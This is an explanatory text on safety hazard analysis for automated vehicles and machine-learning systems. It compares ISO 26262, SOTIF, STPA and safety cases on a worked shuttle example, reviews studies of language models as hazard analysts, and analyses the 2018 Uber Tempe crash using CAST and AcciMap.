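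Pairing every malfunction with every situation also produces far too many cases. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte et al., 2020) describes a project that followed the standard closely and generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios for one limited use. Many were duplicates, because a bad lane estimate, a wrong steering signal and a defective wheel can all send a vehicle into oncoming traffic.

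Their alternative starts from what the vehicle should do in each situation and considers six departures from it. The vehicle can accelerate, brake or turn when it should not, or fail to do so when it should. With 40 malfunctions and 50 situations, the usual method gives 2,000 combinations, while the six departures give 300. This version can also find the barrier hazard if somebody includes the barrier among the 50 situations, because "the shuttle fails to brake for people in the road" does not require a broken part.

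### Searching for triggering conditions

The SOTIF process starts from the intended function and looks for conditions in which it is not good enough. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person uses a mapped crossing | The shuttle drives downhill in rain at 20 km/h |
| **Unknown** | A heron lands on the verge | A barrier sends people into the road |

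Developers describe the function and its operational design domain, look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they improve the function or restrict its use. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, aiming to reduce both. To judge what is acceptable, a team might require the system to be no riskier than a competent human driver, then turn this into a measurable target. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of at most one undesired event per million kilometres.

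Both published lists of ODD attributes include temporary structures, so an analyst using either list would probably ask what a barrier changes. The camera engineer would answer that the detector handles barriers well, and the planning engineer would add that the reaction time depends on the map. Together they would have found the insufficiency (a 1.5-second delay away from mapped crossings) and the triggering condition (anything that makes people cross elsewhere).

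They can also estimate how much it matters. If construction work closes a footpath on 10 days a year, the shuttle makes 40 trips a day, and somebody steps out too close to it on one trip in a hundred, they can expect four dangerous encounters a year, which is more than any sensible safety target allows.

The discovery depended on two engineers from different teams being in the same conversation. The obvious repairs, such as a shorter delay or a lower speed, are also technical. A thorough team could ask why nobody told the makers about the barrier, but the process is less likely to prompt that question.

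### Parts that malfunction analysis rates as harmless

A QM label can lead developers to stop analysing a part's safety too early. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue that developers often take the label to mean that a part cannot cause any safety problem. In their example, a Level 2 feature allows hands-off driving only on motorways. The perception software wrongly places a car on a motorway when it is on an ordinary road nearby. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

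The malfunction analysis rates this event S2, E2 and C2. These ratings total 6, which gives QM, and the analysis assigns the driver responsibility for using the feature in the right place. The SOTIF analysis gives the same severity and controllability ratings. Because both are above zero, ISO 21448 requires the developers to assess the remaining risk. The event therefore still needs assessment under SOTIF after the malfunction analysis has closed it, partly because the ASIL calculation lets an event's rarity offset its severity.

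The argument is right, although it follows almost directly from what the two standards cover. The example shows that a QM part can contribute to a SOTIF hazard, but not how often this happens, and the paper simply assumes that the remaining risk is too high.

The QM label was also borderline from the start. Raising any of the three ratings by one brings the total to 7, which is ASIL A, and a C3 rating is easy to defend for a driver who has let go of the wheel and may be looking at a phone.

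The paper uses this example to derive nine requirements for checking that a car is inside its ODD. One requires the car to synchronise its map with a central server at least every 24 hours. That is sensible, but it would not help the shuttle if the update came at midnight and the contractor arrived at nine. Another requires comparing the car's estimated position with the map, which would not help either because the shuttle's position on Monday is correct.

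### From losses to control

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide STPA into four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA uses "hazard" for a state of the whole system. For the shuttle, the loss is an injury, and the hazard is that the shuttle is moving too fast to stop for people in its path.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back.
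3. Go through every control action and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe control action or otherwise lead to a hazard.

The analysts then turn the results into constraints, which are rules that the design or the organisation has to enforce.

The shuttle's control structure includes people as well as software. The software controls the motor and brakes, and the cameras send it feedback. A technician at the manufacturer controls the map and surveys the route every three months. The park manager sets the timetable and permits contractors to dig, and the contractors decide where the barrier goes. An analysis can also include the developers. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats data scientists' changes to a language model as a control action and looks for ways those changes could be unsafe.

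A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Here are two of the shuttle's:

| How it is unsafe | The software slows the shuttle | The manager suspends the service |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | It doesn't slow down when a barrier has sent people into the road | The shuttle runs as usual on the morning the barrier goes up |
| Given, but harmful | It stops beside the barrier and blocks the way round | Passengers have to get out next to the works |
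| Wrong time or order | It slows down only after 1.5 seconds | The first trip has already left |
| Wrong duration | It speeds up at the end of the barrier, while people are still in the road | Service resumes when the contractor goes home, but the barrier stays |

To explain an unsafe action, analysts examine the controller's process model, which is its representation of whatever it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft landing. The legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a touchdown signal in mid-air. Its process model now wrongly shows the craft on the ground, so the computer disables the thruster and the craft crashes.

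The shuttle's process model shows the footpath as open, but a barrier now blocks it. The technician's next survey is seven weeks away. The cameras can capture the barrier, but no program compares their images with the map. The manager knows about the barrier, but nobody explained that the shuttle depends on where the footpaths are. The contractor followed instructions to keep the lane clear.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe this pattern when they trace many failures of complex systems to unexpected interactions between parts that all work correctly. They add that analysts often miss these interactions because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. If the shuttle's makers had left the manager and the contractor out of their diagram, the table would have no right-hand column.

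STPA gives the makers two constraints. Nobody may close a footpath on the route until the technician has updated the map or the manager has suspended the service, and the software must respond when what the cameras detect doesn't match the map. The analysis doesn't provide a stopping distance or an estimate of how often anyone is in danger.

### A new clause, a requirement and a test

| Method | Starts from | Produces | What it does with the barrier |
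|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 analysis | Functions and malfunctions | Ratings and safety goals | Misses it, but protects against a corrupted map |
| SOTIF process | The intended function and its limits | Insufficiencies, triggering conditions, design changes and tests | Finds the 1.5-second delay, if somebody thinks of barriers |
| STPA | Losses and control structure | Unsafe control actions, their causes and constraints | Finds that the manager's knowledge never reaches the map |

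The makers need the last two results for the barrier and the first for the damaged file. They add a clause to the ODD:

*Temporary works. A barrier, cone or closed footpath within 3 metres of the lane is inside the ODD only if it is on the map before the day's first trip. Any other is outside. The manager checks the route each morning and the shuttle checks it on every trip.*

They also write a requirement for what the shuttle does when the morning check fails or the barrier goes up at noon:

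*If the cameras show a structure within 3 metres of the lane that is not on the map, the shuttle must slow to 8 km/h before reaching it, stay at or below that speed until 20 metres beyond it, and alert the manager.*

At 8 km/h the shuttle stops within 4 metres, even with the 1.5-second delay. The detector's range in drizzle is 6 metres, which leaves a 2-metre margin. At 25 km/h the shuttle travels 10 metres while it confirms a camera detection, then about 14 more as it slows gently. The cameras therefore have to recognise a barrier from at least 25 metres away, which nobody had required before.

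For the test, the makers put up a barrier without changing the map. A dummy moves out from behind it when the shuttle is 6 metres away. The shuttle passes if it reaches the barrier at no more than 8 km/h and stops at least a metre from the dummy. The testers use several kinds of barrier, including some that are not in the training pictures. By the 3/n rule, sixty runs without a failure would support a failure rate below about 5 per cent. That limit isn't very low, which is one reason to keep the morning check.

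The manager's part also needs a test. A contractor who knows about the test asks for permission to close a footpath, and the makers check whether the map changes before the barrier goes up.

### Working through a list of causes

Schnitzer and colleagues built a narrower procedure around their list of 24 causes. It covers the AI component and how people develop it. The team goes through three steps at each stage of development.

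The team first selects the entries that belong to the current stage, and then data scientists and domain experts remove any that don't apply, giving written reasons. Next, the team assesses each remaining entry against a metric and an acceptable limit. A second person reviews entries without a metric, such as poor design decisions. The team then treats whatever exceeds its limit and measures again, because fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, training a network to tolerate noise may lower its overall accuracy. If the team cannot meet a limit, it has to tell the developers and add other safeguards.

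Schnitzer and colleagues tried this on the power-grid network by simulating it in interviews with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. The interviews took four hours over three sessions, and the paper works through four of the 24 entries:

- *Discriminatory data bias* was irrelevant, they decided, because the data consist only of voltages and currents.
- For *lack of robustness*, they would add simulated disturbances to the data, set a limit on the loss of performance and retrain the network if it exceeded the limit.
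- For *transparency to end users*, they proposed a dashboard that shows the operator the signals behind each alert.
- For *data drift*, they would regularly compare new data with the training data.

The paper's conclusion that this demonstrated the framework's effectiveness is too strong. It reports no limits, measurements or retrained network, and nobody counted accidents prevented or hazards missed. The trial does show that two specialists know enough to answer the questions in an afternoon, and that the answers are specific enough to act on.

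The quick dismissal of bias is also questionable. In discussing data drift, the paper notes that the network may perform differently in places with different climates. If it misses more faults in one district, people there face a greater danger of wildfire, even though the data contain nothing about people. The procedure removes dismissed entries before anyone measures anything, so the written reasons for dismissing them are the only chance to catch a mistake.

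### Testing the scope in a safety case

A safety case puts the results of these analyses into an argument that an outsider can challenge. The University of York's guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues, devotes the first of its eight stages to the operating context. Developers describe what the system does autonomously, the domain it operates in, and the scenarios it will meet there. They must then defend the claim that this description "completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation".

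Developers need evidence that the domain description includes every feature that could affect safety, that it describes each feature in enough detail, and that they have identified the relevant scenarios. An assessor can reject the scope on any of these grounds before looking at test results. Descriptions often lack enough detail. The guidance gives the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, where "people" is too coarse because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. The shuttle's developers would also have to explain why "footpath" did not distinguish open footpaths from closed ones. For an office robot, "wall" is too coarse if some walls are translucent and its laser sensor cannot detect them.

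The second stage examines the system's decisions by comparing the real situation with the system's own picture of it. For the shuttle and the barrier, part of the table looks like this:

| People diverted into the road? | In the software's picture? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Slow to 8 km/h | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Continue at 25 km/h | Possible collision |
| Yes | No | Continue at 25 km/h | Possible collision |
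| No | Yes | Slow to 8 km/h | Short delay |

The two collisions need different fixes. Better cameras might help where the software has the wrong information, but not in the second row, where it has the right information and makes the wrong decision, as the Waymo car did when it detected deep water and kept going.

Hawkins and colleagues leave the system's picture of its surroundings out of the final description of a hazardous scenario, because a wrong picture is only one possible cause of the hazard. For example, the scenario "The shuttle continues at 25 km/h when people are in the road" is dangerous whatever the reason, so a requirement based on it covers causes nobody has thought of.

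The guidance recommends checking the scenarios through review by a range of experienced people, simulation, and comparison with field records. The shuttle's makers could start with the park's maintenance diary. If the diary lists 30 footpath closures in three years and the safety case includes none, the scope is wrong.

The guidance covers only the period before deployment and assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. Case studies are still being planned, so there is no evidence yet that safety cases written this way stop more bad designs.

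### How many hazards people find

Very few experiments compare these methods directly. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) gave 21 engineering and computing students three systems to analyse: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used FTA, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system, and wrote down the software safety requirements it found.

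| | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Average share of the types of requirement | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 min | 94 min | 116 min |

STPA found the most flaws but took the longest. Per minute, it found about 10 per cent more than FMEA. Each session had a two-hour limit, which the groups using STPA nearly reached, so they might have found more with extra time.

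The first row, which the paper calls "recall", seems to show each technique's share of the three techniques' combined count, rather than its share of all the requirements there were to find, because the three averages add up to exactly 100 per cent. If so, a requirement that every group missed would not lower any score. Each technique also had only three group reports, written by students with little experience of safety analysis, and none of the systems used machine learning.

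Case studies support the same conclusion. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite a comparison on an aircraft's wheel brakes in which STPA found hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people. Leveson, who invented STPA, led that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than an independent one. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study by Jatho and colleagues that applied STPA to two machine-learning systems, one for monitoring drug prescriptions and one for recognising faces in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Neither study followed the systems into use to see whether the extra findings prevented harm.

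### Language models as analysts

STPA produces a lot of paperwork. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can generate 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control structure from an example in the STPA handbook, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers judged 78 per cent of the unsafe control actions and 98 per cent of the scenarios correct and useful. In two earlier studies by other researchers, no more than about half of the outputs were correct.

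These figures measure how much of the output was worth keeping, which matters to an engineer who has to read it all, but they don't measure how many hazards the model missed. The handbook has also been public since 2018, so its worked examples may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

Software can at least stop a model from skipping a row. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates four empty slots for each control action, one for each way the action can be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the model also writes the control structure, without slots to guide it. If the model leaves out the contractor, the analysis will miss the barrier even when every slot is filled.

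Tetteh and colleagues also ran STPA on the tool itself. The dangers they describe include citing safety standards that don't exist and writing constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Human analysts also write constraints this vague.

The largest test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026), concerns the ISO 26262 ratings. It uses 3,000 cases collected from industrial projects in which certified engineers had analysed one malfunction, unintended drive force, in different situations. *SAFARI* tests nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 of these cases, with two styles of prompt. It scores the models' ratings by macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally and is 1 for a perfect result. It compares the models with a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

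| Rating | Simple rules | Best model | Model results worse than the rules (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 |

The worst errors are those that label a hazard QM when it should have an ASIL. When Wu and colleagues showed the models three worked examples, the models gave a QM label to 14.9 per cent of the cases that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C. This rose to 41.0 per cent when the models were also asked to write out their reasoning first. The same change raised one model's accuracy on the ASIL from 24 to 53 per cent. Accuracy is a poor measure here because QM is a very common answer in these data, so a model can raise its accuracy by choosing QM more often.

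The model also sometimes rates a hazard too high. In one case, a car is already slowing from 40 km/h and a pedestrian is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated this easy to control and gave it ASIL B, while the model rated it almost uncontrollable and gave it ASIL D. Following the model's rating would waste money but probably not hurt anyone.

The models were very good at naming the people at risk but bad at describing how the accident would unfold. Their descriptions often lost points for leaving out details such as a slope or a slippery road, and no model scored above 0.2 out of 1. The scoring may be partly unfair, because in the paper's own example the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road that does not appear in the scenario as printed.

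The engineers aren't a perfect standard either. Two reviewers agreed on about 90 per cent of the answers before a third settled the rest, and they were checking existing work, which makes agreement easier. Newer models may well do better. For now, a language model looks useful for suggesting hazards for a person to check, but unsafe for deciding which ones to drop.

### Whether a list can ever be complete

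None of these methods can prove its own list complete. Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can list every scenario for an open environment such as a city street. STPA can cover every action in a control structure, but nothing guarantees that the structure includes everyone who matters. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing causal scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This helps with gaps inside the structure.

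A team can still get some idea of how much it has missed. Suppose two groups analyse the shuttle separately. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's hazards. If it finds about half of all hazards, the total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

When two groups search a design for hazards separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many hazards both groups missed. If they have found 50 between them and the estimated total is 60, about 10 are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate assumes that the groups work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number missing is probably higher. Even so, if the two lists hardly overlap, the makers should keep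 looking.

An incomplete list of hazards is also a much smaller problem if the protections don't depend on it. The makers wrote the 8 km/h rule because of a barrier, but it applies to anything beside the lane that isn't on the map. The shuttle would slow for a skip, a fallen branch or a burger van even if nobody had listed them, though the rule wouldn't help with other kinds of hazard, such as low sun.

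## Finding design flaws after an accident

After an accident, an analyst knows at least one set of conditions that led to harm but still has to find out whether the design contributed. The most obvious explanation is often a careless person or a broken part.

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good case to learn from because the car recorded so much. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental automated system was driving a modified Volvo on a test route when the car hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency but was looking at a phone.

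### A procedure for the analyst

| Step | Supports a design cause | Counts against one |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the timeline | The system had enough time and information to prevent the harm | The danger appeared too late for any practical design |
| Compare the conditions met with those declared | The conditions were inside the ODD, or outside it with nothing to prevent use | Somebody defeated a sound safeguard to use the system there |
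| Separate malfunction from behaviour as designed | An identical, healthy copy does the same with the same inputs | A broken part explains the behaviour |
| Trace the behaviour to its origin | A requirement, assumption or omission accounts for it | The behaviour contradicts a clear requirement |
| Test a different design | The change prevents the harm without creating worse problems | The harm happens anyway |
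| Ask why review missed the flaw | Nobody looked, or somebody overruled a warning | Reviewers weighed the risk and had good reasons to accept it |

Investigators who find a broken part still need to examine the design, because designers should plan for foreseeable faults. The last step of the investigation mostly concerns the organisation. Even a careful review can approve a flawed design.

### Applying the procedure to Tempe

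The following timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software labels them a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | The laser scanner detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
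| 2.6 s | The label changes to "bicycle"; the software soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | The label returns to "other"; the software plans to steer round the object |
| 1.2 s | The label returns to "bicycle", now in the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the wheel |
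| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The crash happened within Uber's declared operating conditions. Uber allowed tests by day and night on mapped roads, at up to 45 mph, in most weather. The road was dry and had working street lights. According to Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, operators regularly encountered people crossing the road away from crosswalks during tests, and their training covered this.

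The investigators also found no malfunction. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and the car had no relevant mechanical defect. An analyst could check further by replaying the recorded sensor data through an intact copy of the software. If the copy made the same mistakes, a fault in that one car would be a very unlikely explanation.

Several design choices account for the behaviour. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crossing was trying to cross. Uber added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If a collision was unavoidable after the pause, the software did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber relied on the operator to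 do that, and had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

The best evidence for this step is a requirement or design note written before the accident. An explanation a company gives afterwards may be true, but the company has had time to choose it.

Some of these choices mattered more than others. When the pause began, the car was doing 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22.3 metres from the pedestrian. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared. If the car had braked that hard at once, its speed at impact would have been

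√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) = 7.8 m/s

or about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With that limit in place, removing the pause and braking for an unavoidable collision would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph.

To stop completely within both limits, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The laser scanner had first detected the pedestrian three seconds earlier. The failure to predict the pedestrian's path therefore looks more important than the pause.

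Since the crash, Uber has changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. This is a sensible repair, but it may not have been enough by itself, because even when the label stayed at "vehicle" long enough to build up some history, the software still predicted movement along the next lane. The revised software would need a test on the recorded data from the crash. It would also need a test on thousands of ordinary trips to count false alarms, because a car that brakes for everything would pass the first test.

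Macrae reports that Volvo's emergency braking would probably have prevented a fatal collision if Uber had left it on. This is a stronger counterfactual because the braking system was already in the car.

### Why Uber's reviews missed the flaws

Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no safety management system, which is an organised way to find risks, assign responsibility for them and check that the controls work. In October 2017, the division cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could have checked recordings to see whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely did.

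The NTSB concluded that these failings came from an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised the regulators, because Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests and NHTSA only invited companies to submit safety self-assessments.

On its own, the NTSB's statement of probable cause gives a poor idea of what the agency wanted to change. It puts the operator's failure to watch the road first and lists Uber's failings, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. But none of the NTSB's six recommendations is addressed to operators. Two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber, which the NTSB asked to finish setting up a safety management system.

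After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and re-enabled Volvo's automatic braking. These changes are evidence that a safer arrangement was feasible, but they don't prove that anyone at Uber recognised the danger beforehand.

### CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the counterpart of STPA for analyzing past accidents. The analyst uses the same kind of control structure, but asks which control actions were unsafe, rather than which could be, and why they made sense at the time.

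The analyst first identifies the hazard and the safety constraint that the accident violated. At Tempe, the constraint could be that a test car must not hit a person whom its sensors detect in time to stop. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to record for each component: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the reasons in its context, and the flaws in its mental or process model. Part of the result for Tempe might look like this:

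| | Driving software | Operator | Uber's managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Avoid people in the road | Watch the road and take over | Control the risks of testing |
| Unsafe action | Delays braking by one second | Looks at a phone | Leave one operator alone without routine checks |
| Context | Uber wants fewer false alarms | The car has driven itself for 19 minutes on a repeated route | A tablet has simplified the monitoring task |
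| Flawed model | A new label means an object with no past | The car will probably cope | One person will stay alert |

Investigators can only guess at the operator's flawed mental model, because no recording shows what a person believed. An interview may help, but an operator facing blame has reason to be guarded. The software's model is easier to establish because investigators can read the code and the logs.

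### AcciMap

An AcciMap is a diagram that places the causes of an accident on levels, usually six. The levels run from equipment and surroundings at the bottom, through staff, managers, the company and regulators, to government policy at the top. Arrows show how a decision on one level affected events on another. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced the method in 1997.

The analyst starts by listing everyone who shared responsibility for safety, then asks what each did or failed to do. For the shuttle and the unmapped barrier, the analyst might draw an arrow from the makers' schedule of surveying every three months to the outdated map, and another from the map to the shuttle's slow reaction.

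An AcciMap can easily include parts of the surroundings that control nothing, such as a confusing footpath, which CAST handles less well. CAST is better at explaining why a person or program made a particular decision. AcciMap has no built-in list of causes, which makes it easy to adapt to a new field but also means two analysts may draw quite different maps of the same accident.

### Two academic reanalyses of Tempe

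*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, applies eight methods, including CAST and AcciMap, to the Tempe crash. Their AcciMap has eight levels, because they added national committees and international influences. It contains 39 decisions, actions and events, and they list 21 possible recommendations, from international standards for road tests to putting phones in the glovebox.

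The researchers preferred AcciMap overall, but they rated the methods' practicality themselves and acknowledge that most of the methods have little or no evidence of reliability or validity. These limits weaken the comparison. The study supports AcciMap as a convenient way to organise a broad investigation, but not as a more accurate way to find causes.

Their evidence was also incomplete, because they relied on the NTSB's short preliminary report and news articles. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), a version of the analysis for Britain's RAC Foundation, appeared eight months before the final report. They describe the road as unlit and recommend better lighting, but the NTSB found that it had street lighting. They also attribute the lack of braking to the disabled Volvo system. The final report shows that Uber's own software could brake hard but was designed to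 hold back. The method could not correct these errors or show which arrows rested on them.

Stanton and colleagues usefully point out that the central reservation had a brick path that looked like part of a crossing, on a direct route to a homeless shelter, with signs prohibiting crossing there. The NTSB describes the path and the signs, but its findings about the pedestrian mention only the unsafe crossing and possible impairment by drugs. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. The path's design encouraged a predictable mistake, much as a self-driving car encourages its operator to look away.

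Macrae analysed 48 documents, including the NTSB's files, Uber's safety reviews and press investigations, and sorted the causes into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to learn) and cultural. The one-second pause is a structural cause because it let a small problem grow into an emergency. The failure to learn from people crossing during earlier tests is an epistemic cause.

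Macrae differs from the NTSB mainly in trying to explain why Uber's safety culture was poor. Press reports describe an internal goal of launching a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018 and a new target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. A few days after setting that target, Uber reportedly removed the software's emergency braking to reduce sudden manoeuvres. According to other reports, near misses waited days for review and staff had no authority to ground the cars.

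This explanation is plausible and goes further than the NTSB's, but it rests partly on what insiders told journalists. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that passenger comfort influenced the braking decision. Uber also had a safety reason for that decision, since needless hard braking can surprise the driver behind.

Macrae calls the framework provisional. It came from this one accident, so its good fit with the accident doesn't test it. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) later adapted it to AI in healthcare, which is a better test of whether the categories are useful elsewhere.

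### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge past decisions as if people could have known the outcome. Dobbe notes that it draws attention to what an operator did wrong and away from what seemed logical in the circumstances. In the Tempe case, the engineers who chose the one-second pause knew only that some alarms would be false. Readers of the timeline also know that the object labelled "other" was a person about to die.

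An analyst can reduce hindsight bias by using only information that was available before the accident. By this standard, people crossing the road outside crosswalks were a foreseeable danger, because Uber had trained its operators to look for them. The striped cladding that confuses the shuttle's detector is harder to judge. The makers could have discovered the problem by testing, but nothing about the building would have led them to suspect it.

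Another check is to give reviewers the original design documents, mixed with documents for systems that had no accident, without telling them which is which. If they identify the same flaw, hindsight is a less likely explanation for the criticism. If they also raise 50 equally serious concerns, the flaw was harder for the original team to single out than it seems after the accident.

### The dispute over "human error"

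The operator at Tempe did make a mistake. The operator was streaming a television show, which is hard to attribute to a confusing display. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. It ruled out fatigue, impairment and lack of experience with the system.

But the NTSB also calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seems to work. Dobbe draws from Leveson the lesson that operator error is a product of its environment. On that view, replacing one operator with another leaves most of the danger in place. Dobbe also warns that frontline operators can take the blame for wider failures they had little or no control over.

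Both accounts can be true. The operator failed to do the job, and Uber designed a job that people often fail to do. The practical disagreement is about what to fix, and that depends partly on how many other operators looked away for as long. If one in a hundred did, supervising individuals might be enough, but if thirty in a hundred did, Uber needed a different arrangement.

Nobody can calculate that share, because Uber reviewed its recordings only occasionally and, as Macrae reports, kept no records of the reviews. According to press reports, Uber's cars needed an intervention every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash. This complicates the complacency explanation, because operators would have been reminded often that the car was unreliable, although many of the interventions may have been minor.

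### Where to stop the causal chain

Each explanation of an accident raises another question. The car braked too late because its software paused before braking. Uber added the pause because of false alarms, and it may have worried about false alarms because it wanted to launch a taxi service. An analyst could continue to the investors who wanted the launch, and then to their reasons for wanting it.

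Where an analyst stops tracing causes affects who has to change. An analyst who stops at the operator will recommend discipline or training, while one who stops at the software will recommend new code. Dobbe suggests drawing the boundary to include the conditions designers have some control over. That works for an engineer, but the NTSB has good reason to look further because it can make recommendations to a state.

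Evidence is usually weaker for causes further removed from the crash. Investigators can calculate how much more the vehicle would have slowed without the pause, but they would find it much harder to show that an approval process in Arizona would have prevented the crash, because an official might have approved the tests anyway. But a better process could also prevent accidents unrelated to labels or braking.

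A sensible rule is to keep tracing causes while there is evidence for the next link and somebody who could act on it. The analyst should state how strong each link is. Leveson argues that the most useful accident models go beyond blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational factors. People who are looking for someone to blame tend to stop as soon as they find someone who broke a rule.

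### What missing data prevents

Uber's test car recorded sensor data, software decisions and video for the whole trip. Consumer cars keep much less, as the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 showed.

In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB had one image per second from the car's forward-facing camera, starting two seconds before impact. At that point the car, travelling at 72 mph, was about 65 metres from the stopped vehicles, but an alert driver would have needed 117 metres to stop. The images therefore begin too late to show whether the vehicles were visible when such a driver would have had to react. Whatever the method, an analyst can't fully test whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash.

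Investigators had to reconstruct the San Antonio crash from records that covered different things over different periods. One set of data that the car sent to Ford covered driving modes, hands-off alerts and speed, but ended about five and a half minutes before the crash. Other records covered the driver's gaze in the last seconds.

Missing data affects almost every step of the procedure. Without the software's list of detected objects, an analyst cannot tell whether a car failed to detect an obstacle or detected it but did not brake. The analyst also needs to know which software version was running to replay the event properly. A missing record is not evidence that the design worked, though a company may be tempted to present it that way.

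Designers choose what a system records. The shuttle's makers could design it to save the last 60 seconds of sensor data, object labels, planned actions and active ODD limits whenever it brakes hard or touches something. They should also save data on near misses, which are more common than injuries and easier to discuss openly. No US federal rule requires cars to record data about partial automation. The NTSB found that, as a result, critical information remains inconsistent and inaccessible to police, investigators, regulators and even carmakers.

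### Incident databases as evidence

NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driving automation. Investigators can use these reports to find patterns across crashes, such as several cars of one model hitting stationary vehicles at night. The patterns can help them decide where to look, but the reports seldom contain enough information to identify a design cause.

As the Autopilot review showed, manufacturers learn about crashes in different ways. The NTSB found that Ford's data-collection programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment. It also found that the number and sources of reports differed so much between manufacturers that NHTSA's data are probably not comprehensive. If two equally safe models each have 100 crashes, but one maker learns of 80 and the other of 20, the first model will look four times as dangerous.

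Even when a crash is reported, the report may lack details that investigators need. NHTSA had to leave 14 per cent of the crashes out of its Autopilot review because it had too little information about them.

Most road-crash data also describe only the lowest levels of an AcciMap. Stanton and colleagues point out that collection focuses mainly on driving, equipment and surroundings. If a form has a box for "driver distracted" but none for "manufacturer removed a safeguard", counting the forms will make distraction look like the main cause. They suggest combining AcciMaps from many crashes to find recurring decisions, but that requires a reliable classification scheme and much more information about companies and regulators.

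Sources can differ even on a simple measurement, such as how long an operator looked away from the road, and deciding whether a crash had a design cause requires much more judgement. For the Tempe crash, Macrae cites NTSB figures of 34 per cent of 31.5 minutes, or nearly 11 minutes, while Stanton and colleagues cite a police count of 6 minutes 47 seconds. The two measurements may have covered different parts of the trip or used different definitions of a glance.

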